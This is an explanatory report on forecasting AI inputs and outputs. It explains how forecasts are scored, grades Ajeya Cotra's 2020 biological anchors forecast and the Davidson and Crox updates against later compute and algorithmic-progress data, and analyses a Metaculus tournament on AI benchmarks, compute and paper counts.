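# Forecasting AI inputs and AI outputs: how accurate past forecasts were, and which indicators give early warning

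## Inputs, outputs and how a forecast is scored

AI forecasting means making dated predictions about artificial intelligence that others can later check against events. Some predictions concern inputs, such as how much companies will spend, how many chips they will buy, and how much computing power the largest training run will use. Others concern outputs, such as the best model's score on a test, the number of people who use AI, or the number of jobs it eliminates. Forecasters include research groups that build trend models, online platforms that pool volunteers' estimates, banks that publish spending projections for investors, and superforecasters recruited by some studies, who are generalists with an excellent record on earlier short-range questions.

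A common belief in the field is that AI inputs are easier to forecast than outputs, because companies order chips and sign power contracts well before the models that will run on them exist, while capabilities can't be ordered in advance. If the belief is right, governments and developers who want early warning of dangerous AI should watch the inputs. Enough forecasts have now come due to test it, but the test requires a rule for what counts as an input and a fair way to score forecasts that missed.

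In this report, an input is a quantity that goes into building AI, such as spending, chips, electricity, computing power or training data. An output is what AI systems can do, how widely people use them, or what that use changes in the world.

### From money to effects

The chain starts with capital expenditure (capex), which is company spending on long-lived assets. For AI, these are mostly data centers and chips. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan up to $828 billion of capex in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Much of that money buys chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates on its data page *AI chips* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

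Developers run those chips for weeks or months to train a model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, this takes. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

The finished model is then tested on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of model ability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe this score in *The Epoch Brief* as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Another measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, put Claude Mythos Preview's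 time horizon at at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

Use comes next. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. You and Bye (2026) estimate in *An update on AI's most important number* that by August 2026 customers were paying almost ten billion dollars a month for Claude and GPT models. Effects on society come last and are the hardest to measure. You and Bye offer a crude gauge of economic weight by comparing AI revenue with the world economy, of which it is already about one-thousandth the size, but this leaves out wages, jobs and harms.

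AI inputs and outputs are only loosely linked. OpenAI's GPT-5 set a new state of the art when it was released, even though OpenAI trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that the company had found large gains in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from raw text, and that applying them to a bigger model would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives an earlier example. Training OpenAI's o1 model to reason probably took less than a tenth of the compute used in the first training stage of GPT-4o, and each operation used for reasoning training improved ability far more. A forecaster could therefore have predicted total training compute correctly and still been wrong about capability.

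The points on the chain that matter most for safety are capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. An indicator is useful if it changes before a model reaches such a threshold, and the time between the two is called the lead time.

### Quantities that sit on both sides

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. It counts as an input because it goes into building AI, but researchers can't measure it directly. They infer it from how well models perform.

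Algorithmic progress is usually expressed through effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP with methods four times as efficient as the base year's has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains that if each year's innovations halve the compute needed for the same result, effective compute doubles every 12 months. The paper measured a doubling time of about nine months for image recognition. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gave a median estimate of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

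At a constant rate over five years, the slow end of that interval gives an 18-fold gain and the fast end gives a gain of about 10,000-fold. The estimate also depends on the performance level the researcher chooses as a target. Hernandez and Brown had earlier estimated that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, halved every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* attributes part of the gap between the two estimates to that low target, which tends to understate progress.

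Efficiency may not be an input separate from compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence, partly extrapolated, that two innovations could account for most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older network design called the LSTM to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both improve efficiency more at larger scale. Since compute budgets for notable models were growing about 4.1-fold a year, much of the apparent progress from new ideas may have come from applying the same ideas with more compute. If so, a forecaster who overestimates compute will also overestimate efficiency, and the two errors will multiply.

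Revenue raises the opposite difficulty. It is an output, because it results from deployment, but it also pays for the next round of data centers. You and Bye call this the compute feedback loop. The sums are large enough to matter, as the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Forecasters can base next year's capex on orders already placed, but a forecast of capex five years out depends on an implicit forecast of how useful AI will be by then, so it is partly a forecast of outputs.

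Pretraining loss, a third awkward case, measures how well a raw language model predicts text or, equivalently, compresses it. Developers often express it as perplexity, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a common measure for them to use. It belongs with the outputs because it measures a model's performance. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it misses everything added later by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and reward.

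### Measuring a miss

For quantities that grow several-fold a year, the ratio of outcome to forecast is a better measure of error than the difference between the two. The difference is nearly useless because errors in the latest years far outweigh those in earlier ones. The base-ten logarithm of the ratio gives the error in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a ratio of 10 is an error of 1 and a ratio of 2 is an error of about 0.3.

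Here is an example with invented numbers. The largest training run so far took 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the record has tripled every year. A panel forecasts the record two years ahead. The panel's median forecast is 5 × 10²⁵, and it puts 80% of its probability between 2 × 10²⁵ and 12.5 × 10²⁵. Two years later, the record is 10 × 10²⁵.

| Forecast | Value (10²⁵ FLOP) | Outcome ÷ forecast | Error in orders of magnitude |
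|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Panel median | 5 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Trend, tripling each year | 9 | 1.1 | 0.05 |

The panel gave a range as well as a median. If its distribution was bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the outcome fell at about the 83rd percentile, so the median was too low but the outcome was within the range. One such result proves little, but over many questions the percentiles at which the true values fall should spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they cluster near the top, the forecasts were too low, and if they cluster at both ends, the forecasters were overconfident. An analyst for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2023) ran this check on AI questions, and first had to reverse those where a lower number meant faster progress. Pooling can also hide errors, since forecasts that are too high and forecasts that are too low may look unbiased when combined.

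Yes-or-no questions need a different measure. The record passed 8 × 10²⁵. Suppose the panel had also given that a 25% chance. The simplest measure is the probability given to what happened, here 25%. Two standard scores build on it. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the Brier score as (y − q)² and the logarithmic score as −y log q − (1 − y) log(1 − q), where q is the forecast probability of the event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In this form, lower is better for both.

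| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 1.39 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |

In the bottom rows, the Brier score hardly changes between 5% and 1% because it can never exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty keeps rising and has no upper limit. A forecaster who was confidently wrong once can therefore have a tolerable Brier score but a terrible logarithmic one. Both scores are strictly proper. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005) explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, this means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting her true beliefs.

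Published scores are easy to misread because, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) warns, the literature contains both scores for which higher is better and scores for which lower is better. Open Philanthropy's analyst used a logarithmic score for which higher is better and zero means no better than spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. For forecasts of a number, the platform Metaculus also uses the continuous ranked probability score, which amounts to averaging the Brier scores for the question "will it be below x?" over every possible x.

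Calibration is a separate measure of forecast quality. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events she rates at 70% happen, and likewise at every other level. The panel's Brier score of 0.56 on a single question is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. But if the panel gave 25% to four such events and one happened, it was perfectly calibrated on those four, and its average Brier score was 0.19, which is better than 0.25.

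### What to compare a forecast with

A forecast's score means little without a baseline to compare it with. Metaculus compares its forecasts with a constant 50% on yes-or-no questions and with a uniform distribution on numerical ones. These baselines are easy to beat because they assume no knowledge, and every forecaster knows at least the current situation.

The "no change" baseline uses that knowledge by forecasting the current value. In the example, the panel's error was 70% lower than the no-change error, but trend extrapolation, which continues the past growth rate, did better than the panel. A forecaster who beats no change but loses to trend extrapolation has recognized that the quantity is growing but added nothing useful beyond that. No change is still a useful baseline for other questions. On whether a legislature will pass a certain law by December, for example, it means a low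 probability and is often hard to beat.

The choice of a trend's starting year can make the same forecaster look good or bad. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The 2.5-fold figure for chip sales covers quarterly additions since 2024, after a roughly sixfold surge in 2023 that Epoch AI links to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Extended over five years, the two rates give results that differ by a factor of four.

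Trends can also change abruptly. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on code it had held back from training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extrapolating from the first four years would have missed the change.

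### What can spoil the comparison

Differing horizons are the most obvious problem in comparing input and output forecasts. A small error in an estimated growth rate barely shows after six months but compounds over six years, so a set of short-range input forecasts will look better than a set of long-range output forecasts even if the forecasters understood both equally well. Scores from Metaculus and from Open Philanthropy's analyst are also not comparable, because Metaculus averaged each forecast's score over the whole life of the question, while the analyst scored the forecast as it stood when the question closed, with the benefit of all the news up to then.

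Scores also depend on the choice of questions. Some questions are harder than others. Even someone who knew the exact chances would average a Brier score of 0.21 on events with a 30% chance and 0.09 on events with a 10% chance. Other questions measure the wrong thing. The compute questions that Open Philanthropy's analyst examined included the total computing power of the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. These machines mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the top ones have no graphics chips, so a wrong forecast of their total power is weak evidence about how well the forecaster understands AI hardware.

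The last difficulty is that the true value is often uncertain, for inputs as well as outputs. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers an estimated 10–20% of existing capacity. Within a day of Anthropic's disclosure about 10²⁶ FLOP, users of the forum LessWrong disagreed about which models it covered. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) took it to apply mostly to the company's frontier models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it concerned most of the year's releases, and that the largest models could have used more. A forecast of the size of Anthropic's largest training run of 2026 therefore can't yet be scored.

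Time horizons have the same problem at the top of the scale. METR described the 16-hour result as near the limit of what its tasks could measure. A result of "at least 16 hours" shows that a forecast of 12 hours was too low, but it can't be used to score a forecast of 40 hours. Time horizons also depend on the success rate used. *My picture of the present in AI* called the 50% figure unreliable for the best models of its time and put the time horizon of the best public models at a little over an hour for 80% success.

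## The 2020 biological anchors forecast: spending, chip prices and algorithms

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to use forecasts of AI inputs to predict when an AI output would arrive. Open Philanthropy wanted to know when to expect human-level AI, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Cotra made the question more precise by asking about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system, and then when someone could afford that much. Because she forecast spending, chip prices and algorithms separately, we can use later data to see which of those forecasts were wrong.

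### From the brain to a date

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, started from an estimate that the human brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Since the neural networks of 2020 seemed cruder than brains, she guessed that a transformative model would need about ten times as many, or 10¹⁶. Networks of a given type perform a fairly constant number of operations per parameter (a number that the network learns), so she also estimated that the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

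The cost of training such a model then follows from a formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the number of operations the model performs for each second of its experience. H is the effective horizon length, roughly the seconds of experience the model goes through before it gets one useful piece of feedback. The last term is how many pieces of feedback a model with P parameters needs, with K and α estimated from experiments on smaller models.

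H, the time a model waits for feedback, matters most. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback about once a second, while a model learning to manage long projects might get it only after years. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the choice of H can change the estimate by more than seven orders of magnitude.

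She therefore split the brain-sized network into three cases and added three other anchors. For each of the six, she also made an assumption about how long better algorithms would take to halve the compute needed.

| Anchor | Basis | Median need in 2020 (FLOP) | Assumed halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain while it grows up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 3 years |
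| Genome | Brain-scale computation, about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback over weeks to years | 10³⁸ | 2 years |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 2 years |

Cotra combined the anchors into one probability distribution, with most of the weight on the three brain-sized networks. She also capped the total gain from algorithms at two to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor.

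On the supply side, a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, and Cotra expected that number to double every 2.5 years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. Spending would then double about every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output, which would happen in the early 2040s on these assumptions. The most expensive training run in 2025 would therefore use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP (4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar times 10⁹ dollars).

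For each year, the model compares the amount of compute someone could afford with a probability distribution over the amount needed to train transformative AI. The share of the distribution below the affordable amount is the probability that someone could train such a system by that year. This probability passes 50% in about 2050.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Most of the change in her median came from lowering her requirements for transformative AI. She now thought that a system able to automate most machine-learning research would be enough, because it would speed up everything else, and that developers could probably train one with short-horizon feedback. She had also found that a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much compute as she had assumed. She expected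 growing investment to speed up research, but did not simply put a higher rate of algorithmic progress into the model.

### Spending was right for 2025

Alexander graded the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and concluded that Cotra was close on spending and chip prices but badly wrong on algorithms.

Her forecast of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2025 was very accurate. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, so she was off by 0.1 orders of magnitude after five years. Superforecasters later gave much lower numbers for the same quantity.

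Some of this was luck, because Cotra assumed too much spending and too little compute per dollar, and the two errors partly cancelled. If a dollar bought ten times as much compute as she thought, a run of this size should have cost much less than $1 billion. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of early 2025, cost about $400 million.

Cotra's growth rates should be judged separately. GPT-3, the most advanced model when she wrote, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so her forecast for 2025 implied that training compute would grow roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports fivefold annual growth for frontier language models since 2020. It also reports that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, a little faster than the 1.32-fold a year in Cotra's model.

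After 2025, however, she expected growth in spending to slow sharply, to a doubling every two years, or about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's trend for training costs is 3.5-fold a year. Over five years, spending would multiply by about 6 at her rate and by about 525 at Epoch AI's. It is too early to judge her forecast for the second half of the decade, but the slowdown does not seem to have started in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These company totals include the cost of running models for customers, so they don't show how much a single training run costs. Still, Alexander's favourable grade for spending fits Cotra's 2025 figure much better than her growth rate for later years.

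### Thirty percent or two hundred

Cotra's halving times of two to three and a half years amount to efficiency gains of 22% to 41% a year, or about 30%. Alexander compares this with a measured rate of about 200%, which means the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year.

Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of image recognition. They took six leading open-source models from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet on the ImageNet test. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, which is where their 16-month halving time comes from.

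That is an improvement of 68% a year, so the study accounts for only part of the error. Cotra then assumed a slower rate. In the passage of her report that Alexander quotes, she reasoned that many researchers had worked directly on ImageNet, a narrow task with a clear score. By contrast, she argued, nobody could optimise directly for transformative AI, because nobody had built it, and progress might depend on solving several separate problems. She also read an older survey of six fields of computing as suggesting halving times of 13 to 36 months. On a logarithmic scale, the image study accounts for about 70% of the gap between 30% and 200% a year, and her adjustment accounts for the rest.

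AlexNet's score was too low a target because Cotra needed the rate of algorithmic progress at the frontier, where tasks are hard. Alexander notes that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Cotra adjusted the rate in the wrong direction, though she warned readers that she had given this part of the model "the least time" and that many of them would want to change it.

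The evidence for the 200% figure is limited. The figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which used data up to 2023 and found that the compute needed for the first stage of training halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other estimates, about fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about threefold from a study of prices. But the price study measured how cheaply companies can run open models, after removing the effect of falling chip prices, rather than how much compute it takes to train one. The agreement among the three estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they all measured the same thing.

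Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and finds that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. When it follows only the models with the best algorithms at each date, its central estimate rises to ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025.

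MIRI's number measures something different from Cotra's. It is the rate at which developers need less compute to reach a level of ability that others have already reached, and these later developers can save compute by training on a stronger model's outputs. Anson Ho gives an early example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), where DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of the model it copied and took 3% of the compute. The first developer to build transformative AI will have no stronger model to copy, so a forecast of when that happens should use a slower rate than MIRI's.

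Ho's best guess for all stages of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He acknowledges that the evidence is poor. Developers rarely disclose training compute, benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, and nobody has enough public data on the later stages of training to fit a trend. One critic calculated that a statistical shortcut in Ho's earlier work could have made the growth rate look up to nine times too fast. Tenfold a year also seems implausible because it means a million-fold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have fairly similar designs. Ho suspects that better training data explains much of the gain, along with a few inventions that help more at larger scale.

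Nearly all of these estimates imply that Cotra's 30% is too low, but the size of the error is unknown. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) found that current estimates of efficiency growth differ by an order of magnitude. In his model of whether AI research could accelerate itself without more hardware, learning the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than learning everything else combined.

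### Two reviews with different numbers

Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, published a successor to Cotra's model in 2023. It still compares the compute needed with the compute that is affordable, but adds feedback from automation. In his model, AI automates some tasks before others, and each task it takes over can speed up research on chips and algorithms. When AI can do about 6% of the economy's work, investors notice and spending surges. Davidson's central estimate was that automating every task would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and that automating the easiest fifth would take 10,000 times less. The model put full automation at about 2040, or 2043 in Alexander's account.

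Davidson's way of spreading tasks between easy and hard produces odd results. Suppose new evidence shows that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute, while the requirement for the easiest fifth stays the same. The curve then lowers the compute requirement for the very easiest tasks, and the surge in investment arrives about two and a half years earlier.

In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements, and Alexander drew on this update for his review. But their growth rates for effective compute differ. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth a year and that the real rate was 10.7-fold. Crox puts the expected rate at 2.5-fold and the real rate at about 12-fold.

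The gap between 10.7 and 12 comes from different growth rates for physical compute. Both totals use threefold growth for algorithms, but Alexander multiplies it by 3.6 and Crox by four to five. Epoch AI's current figure for physical compute is fivefold, which is at the top of Crox's range and would bring the total to 15. *Trends in AI* gives no rate for algorithms, so that total still uses the threefold rate from the older estimates.

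The gap between 3.6 and 2.5 is harder to explain. Davidson's original settings had spending on training compute growing about 1.9-fold a year and algorithms improving about 1.2-fold, which together with slowly improving chips comes to roughly 2.5. Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.4. Alexander's 3.6 could be an average that includes the fast growth Cotra assumed before 2025, or it could be a mistake, since he also gives 3.6 for measured growth in physical compute. The better figure for the long-run growth that the two models assumed is 2.5.

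With Alexander's numbers, underestimated algorithmic progress explains about three-quarters of the shortfall in forecast growth. But with Crox's, the errors in physical compute and algorithms are of similar size, because Davidson underestimated the yearly growth of the first by a factor of about two and of the second by a factor of about two and a half. Chip prices changed much as expected, so the error in physical compute came mainly from spending.

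### Twelve orders of magnitude

Alexander estimates that transformative AI would require twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than the AI of 2020. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, that increase takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(g) years.

| Growth a year | Origin of the figure | Years needed | Arrival, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Davidson's original model, per Crox | 30.2 | 2050 |
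| 3.6-fold | Cotra and Davidson, per Alexander | 21.6 | 2042 |
| 8.3-fold | The same, with algorithms at 3.0 instead of 1.3 | 13.1 | 2033 |
| 10.7-fold | Measured growth, per Alexander | 11.7 | 2032 |
| 12-fold | Measured growth, per Crox | 11.1 | 2031 |
| 15-fold | Epoch AI's current compute trend, with algorithms at 3.0 | 10.2 | 2030 |

Raising growth from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold brings the date forward by ten years, and the change in the algorithmic rate alone accounts for eight and a half of them. If growth starts at 2.5-fold, correcting only the algorithmic rate brings the date forward by about 14 years. Cotra's actual model had ceilings and changing growth rates, so the match between the first row and her median of 2050 is partly a coincidence.

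The table also shows why recent disagreements about growth matter less for the date. Raising growth from 2.5 to 3.6 changes the date by almost nine years, while raising it from 10.7 to 15 changes it by a year and a half.

Crox's results suggest that the new growth rates explain only part of the shift to 2030. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but in Crox's own runs, the new growth rates alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research. Extrapolating from that, he lowered the compute needed for full automation 5,000-fold, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. This change alone gave 2032, and the two together gave late 2028. After allowing for slower growth later in the decade and averaging over scenarios, he settled on 2030. He acknowledged that the 2.5% was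 hard to ground in data.

### What the critics got right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, rejected the whole method. In Alexander's 2022 paraphrase, he argued that people kept making estimates from biology and that these had never worked. He joked that two years before the end of the world, someone would publish another one showing that AI was 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 forecast of 2050 was 30 years ahead, but later forecasts in the same tradition gave shorter times. Cotra's 2022 revision gave 18 years, Davidson's model 20 and Crox's update five, so the method doesn't always give 30 years. Yudkowsky could reply that the answers moved because people kept changing the parameters, as with Crox's 5,000-fold cut.

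Yudkowsky also expected a new approach to AI to make the compute calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks this has not happened, since developers have kept scaling up the same kind of network. He counts the reasoning models of 2024 as a change in the trend, but one too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. He may be underestimating them. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that on some benchmarks reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since they appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Yudkowsky's broader argument has held up better. He thought AI would come before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would find something else, and so far the first looks more likely.

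The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist called the model a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, would continue. So far, cheaper chips have contributed much less than higher spending, which accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in compute if training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. The criticism applies better to Cotra's original forecast, in which spending is near its ceiling from the early 2040s and cheaper chips supply most of the later growth in compute. Nostalgebraist's best point turned out to be one he made almost in passing, that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things".

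Marius Hobbhahn, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, had two more years of data when he wrote *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. He correctly expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had forecast. He also argued that she should have used ranges instead of single values for the halving times of chip prices and compute needs. This is the most useful of the criticisms, because Cotra could have used a wider range in 2020 even though no better number for algorithms was available. In the table above, varying the algorithmic rate from 1.3 to 3.0 would have spread the date over most of a decade. Cotra's model instead gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts. Hobbhahn's own most likely window was 2025 to 2040, which has not yet ended.

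### The number nobody has checked

These grades cover only how fast effective compute grows. Data on spending or chips can't show how much of it transformative AI needs. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a reply to the 2026 review, argues that estimating this requirement was always the hard part of the forecast and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander thinks her anchors fit well with how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go, but he admits that this may have been good luck.

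Grok 4, the largest known training run, allows a partial check of the forecast. It used 3.7 orders of magnitude more physical compute than GPT-3, and five years of threefold annual algorithmic gains add 2.4, for a total of about six of the twelve orders of magnitude. Matching the run with 2020 algorithms would have taken about 10²⁹ FLOP, ten times the lifetime anchor, yet AI has not had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. This counts somewhat against the lifetime anchor, the lowest of the anchors, though Cotra forecast when developers could afford to train such a system, and its effects would take longer. It doesn't test the other anchors. At Ho's tenfold annual rate, the run would also have passed the median for the short-horizon anchor, so this check depends on the rate of algorithmic progress.

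If only one anchor is correct, the choice among them matters a lot. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is nearly 13 years of progress at 3.6-fold annual growth and about seven at 10.7-fold. Alexander argues that the choice hardly matters because the high and low anchors cancel out and leave the average near the most plausible case, but this is true only of the average.

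Some of Cotra's successors have stopped using the brain for this step. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts when AI will code so well that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It estimates the effective compute this would require from METR's measurements of time horizons. New data can correct this estimate every few months, which was never possible with estimates based on the brain. But the forecast now depends on an output trend continuing and on a judgment about how long the time horizon must be.

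## Two Metaculus tournaments on computing power, investment and benchmarks

Cotra's forecast was mostly one researcher's work, but Open Philanthropy also commissioned a crowd forecasting tournament on AI progress from Metaculus in 2019. The tournament had prize money and 111 questions, which looked from six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of the questions, all requiring numerical forecasts, had clear answers, and Open Philanthropy published an analysis of the crowd's accuracy. The crowd made its last forecasts on those 69 by April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT came out.

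The questions fell into four categories. Those on compute covered public supercomputers, the price of graphics chips and the largest AI training run. The other three categories covered the number of papers researchers would post in fields such as computer vision, movements in economic indicators such as technology share prices, and record scores on various benchmarks.

### The test for bias

With all 69 questions pooled, the percentiles at which the true values fell showed no sign of bias on a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap from an even spread. The categories looked quite different from one another, however. Averaging the individual results gives these figures:

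| Category | Questions | Average percentile of the true value | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 63 | 0.79 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 37 | 1.21 |
| Compute | 10 | 24 | −0.60 |
| Paper counts | 17 | 23 | 1.00 |

An unbiased crowd would average about 50 in the third column. This crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated compute and the number of papers. It also overestimated the economic indicators, but that error was small enough that it could be due to chance. In a regression, Open Philanthropy found that benchmarks differed from each of the other three categories (p < 0.01 for each).

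Those p-values are probably too small. The tournament often included questions on the same quantity at two or three dates, so the 32 benchmark questions cover only 13 benchmarks and indices. If the crowd misjudged one of them in 2021, it was likely to misjudge it again in 2022, and a regression that treats the questions as independent counts the same mistake more than once.

### What went wrong on each side

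On benchmarks, the crowd often predicted that the existing record would stand. The median forecast for the best score in June 2021 on COCO, a test of recognizing objects in photographs, was 57.4. About a month after forecasting closed, a new paper beat the record, and the best score that June was 58.7. For January 2022 the crowd expected 58.9, and the record reached 63.3. Neither improvement was unusually large compared with those of earlier years. Forecasters seem to have lowered their expectations as months passed without a new paper, when following the trend over several years would have been more accurate.

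But forecasters overestimated progress on some older tests. For the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the median forecast for February 2023 was almost 1.5 million points, but the record was still 43,791. On WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, forecasters expected a best score of 91.6%, but it stayed at 87.8%. A record can stand because the task is hard or because researchers have lost interest in it, so accuracy on these questions depended partly on guessing what researchers would work on.

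The largest misses on compute questions had little to do with AI. Two questions were about how much graphics performance a dollar would buy. The crowd's median forecast for January 2022, made only ten months ahead, was 68.8 points per dollar, about three times the actual figure of 23.2. The analyst blamed supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Six more questions were about the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which the analyst considered a doubtful guide to AI hardware.

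Only two of the ten compute questions were about AI training, and they are weak evidence that the crowd was too optimistic about AI compute. The crowd overestimated the largest training run both times. For January 2022 it expected 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the answer was 1.2 × 10²⁴. For February 2023 it expected 4.9 × 10²⁴, and the answer was 2.7 × 10²⁴. But in March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the second question had covered one more month, the same forecast would have been too low by a factor of at least two.

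Forecasters expected exponential growth in papers to continue, but it slowed. They predicted about 9,600 new papers on language processing in 2021, and researchers posted about 8,100. The analyst also questioned how informative the short-range paper counts were, since they may depend more on conference deadlines than on underlying growth. Among the economic indicators, the crowd overestimated Alphabet's market value in February 2023 by 75%, largely because technology shares had slumped in 2022, a period of fast progress in AI.

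The analyst's tentative reading was that AI was advancing surprisingly fast on well-defined tests, while attention and practical effects lagged behind. He had reservations, partly because most of the questions resolved before ChatGPT's release or very soon after, so the economic and publication data come from a period when few people outside the field used these systems.

### Barely better than ignorance?

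The crowd's average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions that Metaculus had resolved. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero, which is the score for spreading probability evenly. Top forecasters and AI safety experts had averaged 1.766 on the 11 numerical questions in an earlier, smaller Metaculus set. Open Philanthropy suggested that the tournament's questions may have been harder, or that forecasters may have put less effort into them despite the prizes.

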